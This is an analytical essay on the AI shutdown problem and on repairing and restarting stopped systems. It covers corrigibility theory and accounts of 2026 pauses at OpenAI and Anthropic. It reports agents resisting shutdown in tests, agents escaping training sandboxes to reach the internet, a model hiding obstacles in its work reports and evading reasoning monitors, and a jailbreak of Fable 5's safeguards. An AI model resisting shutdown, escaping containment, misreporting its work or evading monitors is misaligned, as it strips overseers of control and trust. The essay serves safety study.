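Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as making serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1, the clerk allows about 73% of genuine batches and 12% of forged ones. An agent that is 70% sure would then get about 0.44 from deferring, compared with 0.1 from acting alone. An agent that is 95% sure would get about 0.68 from deferring and 0.85 from acting alone, so it would still bypass her. The paper's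 example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off-switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. The person may also lack information that the machine has. For example, an agent may have seen a supplier confirm a new bank account, while the clerk sees only that the account has changed. She would reasonably stop the payment, so the agent would serve her better by not asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases. Hudson (2026) summarises the result in *Corrigibility Transformation*, saying that a shutdown request need not mean that shutting down is best. In this example the agent could show the clerk the confirmation, but that would not help if she had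 no time to read it or couldn't understand it.

The game's most demanding assumption is that the machine already tries to do what is good for the person. Hudson calls achieving this a difficult open problem in itself. If training has given the invoice agent the goal of paying as many invoices as possible, the clerk's objection gives it no information about how to pay more of them. The game shows why a well-meaning but uncertain machine would accept a stop, so it is least useful for machines with the wrong goals, which are the ones people most need to stop.

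### Learning without learning to avoid the button

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions through trial and error, without planning to. eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) describes an example from the researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. If sorting a box earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching one earns 1, but rain interrupts half the trips, then fetching earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

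Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), they prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property and that a related method, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Both methods estimate how much reward will follow each action. Sarsa bases its estimate on what the system actually does next, including anything an operator makes it do. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available next, so an operator's override doesn't lower the estimate for the preceding action.

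This fixes a bias that develops during training, but it doesn't deal with an agent that knows about the button and plans ahead. Hudson notes that the method works only if the agent and its shutdown signals are not part of the world it reasons about. An invoice agent that reads an email about its own replacement doesn't meet that condition. Interruptions can also come from an adversary. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues show in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that designers then face a trade-off, because an agent that is more likely to settle on the best policy is less likely to escape a danger the adversary has created.

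### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proves three theorems about why these requirements are hard to combine.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press it if the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower that chance to 2% or raise it to 60%. The agent will lower it if it prefers that the button stay unpressed, and raise it if it prefers that someone press the button. Only an agent with no preference either way might leave the chance at 10%.

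The theorem has six conditions, most of which sound like common sense. The agent's preferences are consistent and don't depend on which other options are available. It thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it ranks higher. It is indifferent to shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about the consequences.

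The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its run is short if someone presses the button and long otherwise, and it can discover zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with four. Because it prefers a short run with four facts to a short run with three, it must also prefer the short run with four to the long run with four, which gives it a reason to get the button pressed. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

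This theorem adds the condition of completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

The Third Theorem shows that an agent willing to wait for a larger reward will also give up a smaller one to affect whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If someone is going to shut it down tonight, and it can spend today preventing this, it will give up today's 50 facts for tomorrow's 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Designers could train impatient agents, but most useful work requires patience.

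Developers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley accepts that this might help but thinks it can't provide real assurance. Developers can penalise each kind of interference they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned to avoid interference in general or only the kinds they penalised. They also can't measure how strong the aversion is, and a large enough opportunity might outweigh it.

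The theorems allow for a shutdownable agent, but show that it must break at least one of their conditions, so a designer can go through the list and ask which one to give up. Armstrong had already suggested adjusting an agent's goal so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Such an agent breaks the condition that preferences don't change with the available options. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that anyone could train an agent to balance its goals so precisely. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but cites earlier work in which such agents failed to be shutdownable in several ways.

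### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Many people have incomplete preferences. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a job as a nurse or as a teacher is better. If she ranked them exactly equal, an extra 10 euros a year for teaching would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

He wants agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths. The invoice agent would prefer paying 50 invoices to paying 40 before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at five. It would then have no reason to give up anything to change when it is shut down.

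In a reply to the blog post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds a rule called Timestep Dominance. The agent rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose the agent can spend the first hour working, which earns 1, or blocking its shutdown button, which earns nothing. Either way, it earns 2 in the second hour if it is still running. Working earns more if the shutdown comes after the first hour and at least as much if it comes later, so the agent rejects blocking the button.

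| When the shutdown comes | Total if it works | Total if it blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| After one hour | 1 | 0 |
| After two hours | 3 | 2 |

Working is better in both rows, so the agent works. Blocking the button would make the second row more likely, but the rule gives no weight to that.

The blog post raises an objection called trammelling. Suppose the agent can't rank days when someone presses the button against days when nobody does, but prefers busy days to quiet ones. It could arrange for the button to be pressed on quiet days and not on busy ones. The number of presses would stay the same and the agent would pay more invoices, but the company would lose control over when the agent stops.

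Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. Resisting nearly always means giving up something the agent values, so the agent already prefers not to resist. This is a good answer unless the agent could keep itself running without giving anything up. In that case, the two columns of the table would be equal and the rule wouldn't forbid resisting.

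There is also some experimental support. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as possible in each. The agents came close to the best possible score for both random choice and coin collection.

Thorstad objects that the second measure hides a loss. If an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent will choose the long run. An agent that picks either run with equal probability will collect 51 on average, yet it still gets a perfect score because it does as well as possible in each run. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax" and notes that this loss can grow without limit. Hudson argues that the agent treats even a tiny chance of running on after a stop command as guaranteed, so the method does not ensure that it will accept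 correction.

The tax would be small for an agent whose hours the company already sets. It would be much larger for an agent running a year-long project, where keeping itself in working order is part of the job.

### Putting stop commands first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution that sounds simpler, giving stop commands absolute priority. The agent would rank its options first by obedience to stop commands and use everything else only to break ties, so no number of paid invoices could outweigh disobeying a stop command.

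If an agent strictly ranks plans by obedience first, its other work matters only when two plans tie, and exact ties are rare. Suppose one plan pays 1,000 invoices and gives a 99.9999% chance that the agent will receive and obey any stop command. A second plan pays none but raises that chance very slightly, because the agent spends the day checking its connection to the control program. The agent would choose the second plan and leave the invoices unpaid. The designer could treat very small differences as ties, but an agent that accepts a tiny loss of obedience at every step may lose much of it over thousands of steps.

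The designer also has to define what counts as obeying a stop command. Hudson gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid towards a target. One tile on its path may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusals, the agent makes a detour to press the button, so that there is no request to refuse. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, the agent goes back to trigger more requests. A rule that gives stop commands priority could produce either result unless it also covers the agent causing or preventing those commands.

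### Goals rewritten to accept changes

Hudson's own design tries to remove both incentives. It takes almost any goal and turns it into one that accepts changes, including shutdown:

1. The designer lets the agent refuse any change at no cost. The agent then has no reason to pay for some other way of avoiding changes.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would do under its original goal if it took the action and refused all changes.
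3. The designer rewards the agent with that predicted value as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses changes.
4. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting changes.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 2, and the direct path has a 50% chance of a shutdown request.

| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
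|---|---|---|
| Goes directly and refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes directly and accepts shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Makes the detour and refuses | 8 | 8 |
| Makes the detour and accepts | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent does best by refusing a shutdown under the original goal, but under the new one it does best by going directly to the target and accepting a shutdown if one comes. Since the reward arrives before the action has any effect, the agent gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

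Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance, which would avoid Thorstad's safety tax. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. In grid-world experiments, agents given standard training resisted changes, but agents given the new goal did not. Language models also behaved better when a prompt described the approach to them.

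The main weakness is that the proof assumes a goal written as a formula, which developers can't install in a language model because they shape its behaviour through training. If the model learns something slightly different, the proof no longer applies. Hudson acknowledges that the design also offers no protection when the agent can prevent changes without giving anything up.

The agent also chooses its actions as if nobody were going to stop it. If the company plans to shut the invoice agent down at five, the agent may still begin a six-hour job at noon and leave it unfinished. Someone else therefore has to plan an orderly shutdown.

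### Systems whose main goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and making that goal hard to reach. If its developers worry that it might learn to hack, for example, they could lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise access in return for useful work. The AI will do the work unless it learns to hack, in which case it will open the safe and switch itself off.

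Conitzer develops the idea with an AI whose primary goal is to shut down and which helps people only if it can't. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI escape and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. Conitzer suggests using this arrangement as a failsafe on top of other safety measures.

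Shutdown is easier to describe to a machine than human wellbeing, and Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding an AI during training whenever it presses its shutdown button. But the goal must also specify how the AI shuts down. Conitzer notes that an AI could achieve shutdown by blowing up the world, or could first create other AI systems to keep it off. An AI trained this way might also learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and then look for a way to press the button and keep running.

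An AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson don't consider this a serious problem, because the worst result is that the AI shuts down and its developers start again. They underrate the danger for an agent with real powers. Suppose a company shuts down any invoice agent that pays a fraudster. An agent that wants to be shut down then has a reason to pay one. Any rule that shuts down such an agent for causing harm would give it the same kind of incentive. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the AI in a laboratory. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test the development process before building systems with other goals.

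Conitzer warns that if the AI keeps switching itself off, its owners may defeat the tripwire by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI goes back to work, without finding out which new ability had let it escape. They may also come to depend on the AI, then lose it when it one day reaches the button and shuts itself off.

### What Thorstad disputes

Thorstad's June 2026 paper examines how people use the shutdown problem to argue that AI threatens humanity's existence. When someone objects that people could simply switch off a dangerous system, the usual answer is that this would be hard. Thorstad asks what it would take to show that a competent AI is likely to resist a shutdown request even when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He concludes that the existing arguments need further assumptions that nobody has adequately defended.

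He argues that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the effect of the request itself. The theorem describes an agent that compares running with not running before anyone has asked it to stop, but a request gives the agent new information. Suppose an agent thinks that if it carries on, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and losing 1,000, and will otherwise gain 10. It expects to gain about 9, so it carries on. Then someone asks it to stop. If people make such requests in 90% of cases where carrying on would cause a disaster and in 1% of other cases, the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster should rise to about 8%. It now expects to lose more than 70 by carrying on, so it has its own reason to stop.

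The calculation works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that cares only about paying invoices would take the same request to mean that it was about to lose its chance to pay more. Thorstad replies that an agent would have to be extremely indifferent to human wishes, not just imperfectly aligned, to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but it is less reassuring about ordinary faults, where the stakes are lower and an agent might reasonably think the clerk is mistaken.

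Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about how trained agents behave in unfamiliar situations. Many goals can fit an agent's training equally well, and Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. For every goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, there are matching goals that each favour a different state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states available, a sufficiently patient agent would shut down only about one time in ten.

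Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because AI systems apply what they learn in one situation to others. An agent that has learned to stop when the clerk asks will probably also stop for a finance director it has never dealt with. He is right that the theorem ignores this, but behavior that is only probable is a weak basis for a safety control.

Experiments can't yet settle whether an AI system will accept a stop. Some models have interfered with shutdown in constructed tests. The rate of interference varies widely between models and is lower in ordinary settings. Researchers dispute how realistic the tests are.

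Thorstad's criticism weakens the claim that catastrophic resistance is likely. But before relying on its agent's cooperation, a company needs positive reasons to believe that this particular agent will stop, and the lack of a proof that agents in general will resist doesn't provide them. His point about the safety tax still matters to the company, which could waste a lot of money training away a tendency that its agent doesn't have.

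### Whether acceptance should be unconditional

The example of a toddler in a self-driving car suggests that a machine should sometimes ignore its off-switch. The same can hold in the off-switch game when the overseer is a competent adult. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a batch is genuine, and the clerk who can stop it makes mistakes 20% of the time. If acting on a genuine batch is worth 1, acting on a false one is worth −2, and stopping is worth 0, the agent should bypass the clerk, because deferring to her is worth 0.74 on average and acting alone is worth 0.85.

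But the agent's confidence may be misplaced. If only 70% of such batches are genuine, acting alone is worth 0.1 and deferring is worth 0.44. Unconditional acceptance leaves the company 0.11 worse off if the agent is right about its own reliability and 0.34 better off if the agent is wrong. The company should insist on acceptance if there is more than about a 24% chance that the agent is overconfident. The agent can't use its own confidence to judge whether it is overconfident.

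Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to disagree, object openly and refuse tasks it judges seriously wrong, as a "conscientious objector". It does not allow Claude to resist shutdown or retraining, even if someone has stolen the model and is running it illegitimately. In that case, Claude should stop helping and become passive.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbade them from pursuing self-preservation or evasion of shutdown as ends in themselves. By itself, this wording does not cover Omohundro's concern that an agent may avoid shutdown in order to finish its task. Other parts of the document partly address that concern by requiring agents to stay within an agreed scope.

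The distinction between refusing work and refusing to stop is sensible. A clerk can pay a supplier by hand if the invoice agent wrongly refuses to, but may have no way to correct the mistake if the agent wrongly refuses to stop. If the agent accepts a stop that turns out to be wrong, that mistake is also easier to repair, as long as the agent's work can wait.

Some work can't safely be stopped at once, so designers should set the conditions for stopping it in the stop procedure rather than leave them to the agent's judgement. The car's designers can give a stop switch to the parents but not the child, and have the switch bring the car to rest at the roadside. The invoice agent should comply with a stop command once the control program has verified who sent it. The agent may report that stopping now would leave a payment half done, but it should not be able to extend the time its designers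 have allowed for winding down.

If an agent accepts every stop command, a thief or a corrupt official who controls the command channel can stop it as easily as its owner can, even when it is behaving well. The channel therefore needs strong protection wherever a wrongful stop could do serious harm.

### Why stops outside the system are still needed

Perez writes that engineers have made real progress on the problem of resistance but have "stopped short of a robust solution". Each design depends on a condition that nobody can yet confirm in a large language model, such as a goal that matches the formula or preferences with gaps in the right places. A model that behaves well in tests may have learned what its developers intended, or something similar that fails in a situation they never tested.

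Even a fully cooperative model can fail to stop, because the command may reach it too late or not at all.

Suppose the invoice agent accepts 99% of stop commands and the bank's control works 98% of the time. If the two fail independently, both will fail in 0.02% of cases. But an agent that refuses a stop might also interfere with the bank's control. If that interference succeeded half the time, both would fail in about 0.5% of cases, or about 25 times as often. The company therefore gets most of the benefit of a second control only if the agent can't reach it.

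External controls also make the internal designs work better. Thornley's and Hudson's proposals both discourage resistance only when resisting would hinder the agent's goals, and a payment limit on the bank's own computers makes resistance either harmful to those goals or useless. Even an agent whose only goal was to get invoices paid would then do better not to interfere with the switch.

It still helps if the agent accepts a stop, because a cooperative agent can finish the payment in progress, list the cases in doubt and hand over its notes. If the bank just cuts off the agent's access, staff have to work all of that out themselves. The company should train and test the agent for cooperation, and give it a short, fixed time to wind down after a stop command. When that time runs out, the control program should revoke the agent's credentials whether or not it has finished.

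## Correcting a stopped system and deciding when it may restart

Once the control program has revoked the invoice agent's credentials, the company has to repair the agent, deal with the payments that went wrong, and decide whether the agent may restart. Finishing one of these jobs doesn't finish the others. For example, improving the duplicate check won't recover money already paid to a stranger, and the fault that caused a double payment still needs fixing after the supplier returns the money.

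### Repairing the system

| Repair | What the company would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Have the bank refuse payments to any new account | The fault remains, and staff must pay new suppliers by hand |
| Patch | Rewrite the duplicate check in the harness | The new check may block genuine orders |
| Return to an earlier version | Go back to last month's model or harness | The old version may have the same fault, or others that the new one fixed |
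| Retraining | Ask the developer to train the model on examples of the mistake | Other behaviour may change too |

The company can narrow the agent's permissions within minutes and without knowing the cause, so it should usually do that first. A patch suits a fault in the harness, where programmers can read the code and work out what else a change will affect. They can't do this with a model, because retraining adjusts weights that also shape the rest of its behaviour. A model that has learned to spot duplicates may have become worse at spotting forged bank details.

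New versions of a model do sometimes get worse in this way. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report on two models released in November 2026. OpenAI had found "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning users could more easily get round the models' safeguards, and had to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse. These were upgrades rather than repairs, but retraining carries the same risk. Good test results for the old model are therefore weak evidence about the retrained one, so the company should repeat all the tests, including those unrelated to duplicates.

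It also needs enough tests of the repair. Suppose the agent used to miss 2% of duplicate invoices and pay them. If the repaired agent catches 100 duplicates out of 100, that may be luck, because an unrepaired agent would do as well about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 150 duplicates, that falls to about 5%. Some of the test invoices should be of kinds not used in the repair, such as a scanned copy with a different invoice number, since the model may have learned only the examples it was trained on.

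### Repairing what the system did

A rollback suits records that the company controls. But restoring the company's ledger to Monday night's version also erases Tuesday's correct entries, which staff must re-enter from the bank statement. They should finish before the agent restarts, because the agent reads the ledger to decide what the company owes.

When a rollback is impossible, the company can take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. It might ask the supplier to return the second payment, or deduct the amount from the next invoice. If one employee requests the refund and another deducts the amount, the company will end up owing the supplier money. Someone should therefore keep a list of the harms and record what the company has done about each.

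The company should also notify the people affected, often before repairing anything, because they can prevent harm that the company can't. A supplier who learns that the agent has leaked her bank details can warn her bank the same day. Since the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

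Some effects are permanent. Nobody can make a stranger forget a trade secret, recover a deleted file that had no backup, or undo an injury. A fraudster who has emptied his account is unlikely to return the money. The company can pay compensation for these harms, but preventing them requires safeguards that apply before the system acts.

### Limiting what nobody can undo

Designers can delay an irreversible step. For example, the bank could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, so that it can still be reversed while a clerk calls the supplier on a number the company already had.

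They can also split a commitment into stages. Instead of sending 40,000 euros to a supplier's changed account, the agent could send 100 and wait for the supplier to confirm that it arrived. If a fraudster had provided the new details, the company would lose 100 euros.

A third method is to require a person's approval, which works best when approvals are rare. A clerk who has to approve 200 payments a day will soon approve them without reading them. If only four of the 200 go to new or changed accounts, she can check those four properly and let the agent make the other payments without her approval.

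These methods slow down honest business, and a supplier close to bankruptcy may need its money today. A manager could be allowed to waive the delay, but fraudsters also claim to be in a hurry, so the manager should still make the phone call.

Developers can release a model in stages for the same reason. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers before offering them more widely for defensive work. A developer can easily add users later, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo attacks already carried out with it.

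### What should justify a restart

Before the company restarts the agent, it should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Does it know what caused the fault?
2. Has it tested the repair against that cause?
3. Has it looked for related faults?
4. Has it satisfied someone who doesn't gain from the restart?

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in early July 2026 without a good answer to the first question. Its security team had rebuilt the server that the agents took over and closed the holes it knew about. But the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones, and within days they were on the internet again. Rebuilding the server also wiped the agents' message board, which would have been useful evidence of what they were doing.

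Sometimes nobody can find the cause, and keeping a useful system off indefinitely is expensive. Suppose it costs 3,000 euros a week to pay suppliers by hand, and one more week of testing would certainly reveal whether the fault is still there. If it is, a restarted agent would do 60,000 euros of damage before someone stopped it. Restarting now is better only if the chance that the fault remains is below:

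3,000 / 60,000 = 5%

A restricted restart needs less evidence. If the bank caps the agent's payments so that the fault could do at most 10,000 euros of damage, the threshold rises to 30%. Even if the cap leaves half the work to the staff and restarting saves only 1,500 euros, the threshold is 15%. The company could therefore restart the agent under a low cap and raise the cap as the evidence improves.

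The fourth question matters because the people who know most about a repair usually want it to have worked. The programmers who wrote the new check want to be finished, and the finance director wants his staff back. An accountant who had no part in the work is a better judge. But an outsider who would be blamed for a bad restart and unaffected by a delay may keep asking for more tests. The company can reduce that risk by agreeing on the required tests beforehand and asking the accountant for written reasons if the tests pass and she still refuses to approve the restart. Pausing the agent should remain easier than restarting it, so the clerk can have the authority to pause it but not to restart it.

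### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted cyber-defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

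*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could have avoided the wider shutdown only by collecting proof of nationality from its users beforehand, which would have seriously intruded on their privacy to prepare for an order that few people expected.

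The evidence for the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its later tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

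If those tests are right, they are a strong argument against the order, because people could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its reasoning. The Amazon report could have justified a short pause while someone checked whether the trick worked for more dangerous requests. It is much weaker support for withdrawing the model for nearly three weeks when, according to Anthropic, it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

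The two sides also disagreed about how the government should use its authority. Anthropic obeyed the order and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this to happen through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, and that an executive order on AI issued shortly before did not provide one. An unexplained order also makes correction harder, since the company has to guess what would satisfy the official who gave it.

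Anthropic corrected the problem with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while someone uses the main model. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

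Some of those false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A user who finds a minor way past the classifier then reaches only requests in that margin, which is where Anthropic places the Amazon finding. A "universal" jailbreak would be far more serious because it would open up a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored the model.

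Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide through Anthropic's own products, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had weaker safeguards. That order makes sense because a restart can limit who uses a system as well as what it can do, and the government knew who Mythos 5's users were.

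Anthropic did fairly well on the four tests for a restart. It knew how the bypass worked and tested the new classifier against it. It kept searching for related faults, partly by inviting outside researchers to report new jailbreaks. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was an outside check, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, it is less clear what the withdrawal achieved.

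According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list includes giving the government early access to important new models, telling it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing computing power for its tests. Early testing could catch a similar fault before release, but the computing power has much less to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restart. A restart should depend only on conditions that concern the fault, because an official who can obtain such concessions by prolonging a stop has a reason to prolong it.

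Perez calls the staged return a "structured reopening" and finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI halted parts of its own work several times, starting in July 2026. Its August account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the first two pauses. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training by trial and reward.

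| When | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet tools | Runs without those powers | New security controls for each kind of work | Some work soon resumed; much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August |
| August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Safer research environments, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
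| September | A research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in internal tests | Its public release | Work on a successor | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic also paused some work after its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that the company had halted external hacking evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

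These episodes were only partial pauses in AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued in August. A partial pause can still be the right response if it covers the dangerous part, and OpenAI aimed its July measures at the powers that the agents had misused. The company went through its research workloads one by one and moved safety research into the new environments first. It tested the safeguards on smaller runs before going ahead with its largest one. This is a sensible order, although some behaviour may appear only in a larger run.

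But the August safeguards did not fully work. In September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring worked much faster than in July, but the network isolation had failed.

OpenAI had better evidence for its October restart. It cut off the models' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the agents' findings under escaping virtual machines, reaching the internet by new routes and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Those abilities had mattered in July, so OpenAI had looked for related faults as well as the one it knew about. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used outside OpenAI. OpenAI says that before training resumed, it fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents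 had found.

No outsider appears to have approved that restart. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

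The repair also dealt mainly with the models' environment. Training offline is a good safeguard because it keeps a model from reaching the internet, whatever the model has learned to do. But it doesn't remove a tendency to look for ways out, and customers will use the finished model with internet access.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with the model itself. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back a finished product because of its behavior, though OpenAI set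 the standard and judged the result.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, but it is unclear how far this solved the problem. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day, so outsiders could not examine the company's case beforehand. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on most alignment tests as the older GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still report better than GPT-6.1, because the comparison is with a different model.

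OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores are less reassuring than they look when the model is better at recognising tests. A developer that restarts or releases a model based on such scores should restrict what the model can do until the developer has evidence from ordinary use.

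### The pressure to restart early

Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that it has tested enough, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI cut its checks short.

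A simple example explains the pressure. Suppose two developers have both paused for a month of safety tests. If one restarts immediately while the other waits, it takes 50 million euros of business from its rival. Restarting without the tests also brings an expected 30 million euros of damage to the developer that does it. The first developer's results, in millions of euros, are:

| | Rival waits | Rival restarts |
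|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −50 |
| It restarts | 50 − 30 = 20 | −30 |

The developer is better off by 20 if it restarts, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both restart and each loses 30. Neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

An agreement to wait would help both developers, but each could gain 20 million by breaking it. They would need a way to detect cheating, such as external evaluators working inside each company, and a penalty of more than 20 million. The pressure to restart also depends on who bears the damage. If strangers bear 25 million of the 30 million in damage, a developer gains 45 million by restarting, so the penalty must exceed that amount. If restarting would cost the developer more than 50 million, it will wait without any agreement. This may be part of why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 despite its rivals, since another public incident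 so soon after the others would have been very expensive.

Many people in the industry say they want to coordinate. Perez cites a July 2026 statement in which 1,293 employees of the leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In his September essay, Amodei proposed coordinated capability checkpoints and embedded evaluators. If every developer had to pass the same checks on reaching a given level of ability, none would fall behind by waiting for the results. Perez points out, however, that these proposals concern the pace of development and do not cover how to stop a system already in operation.

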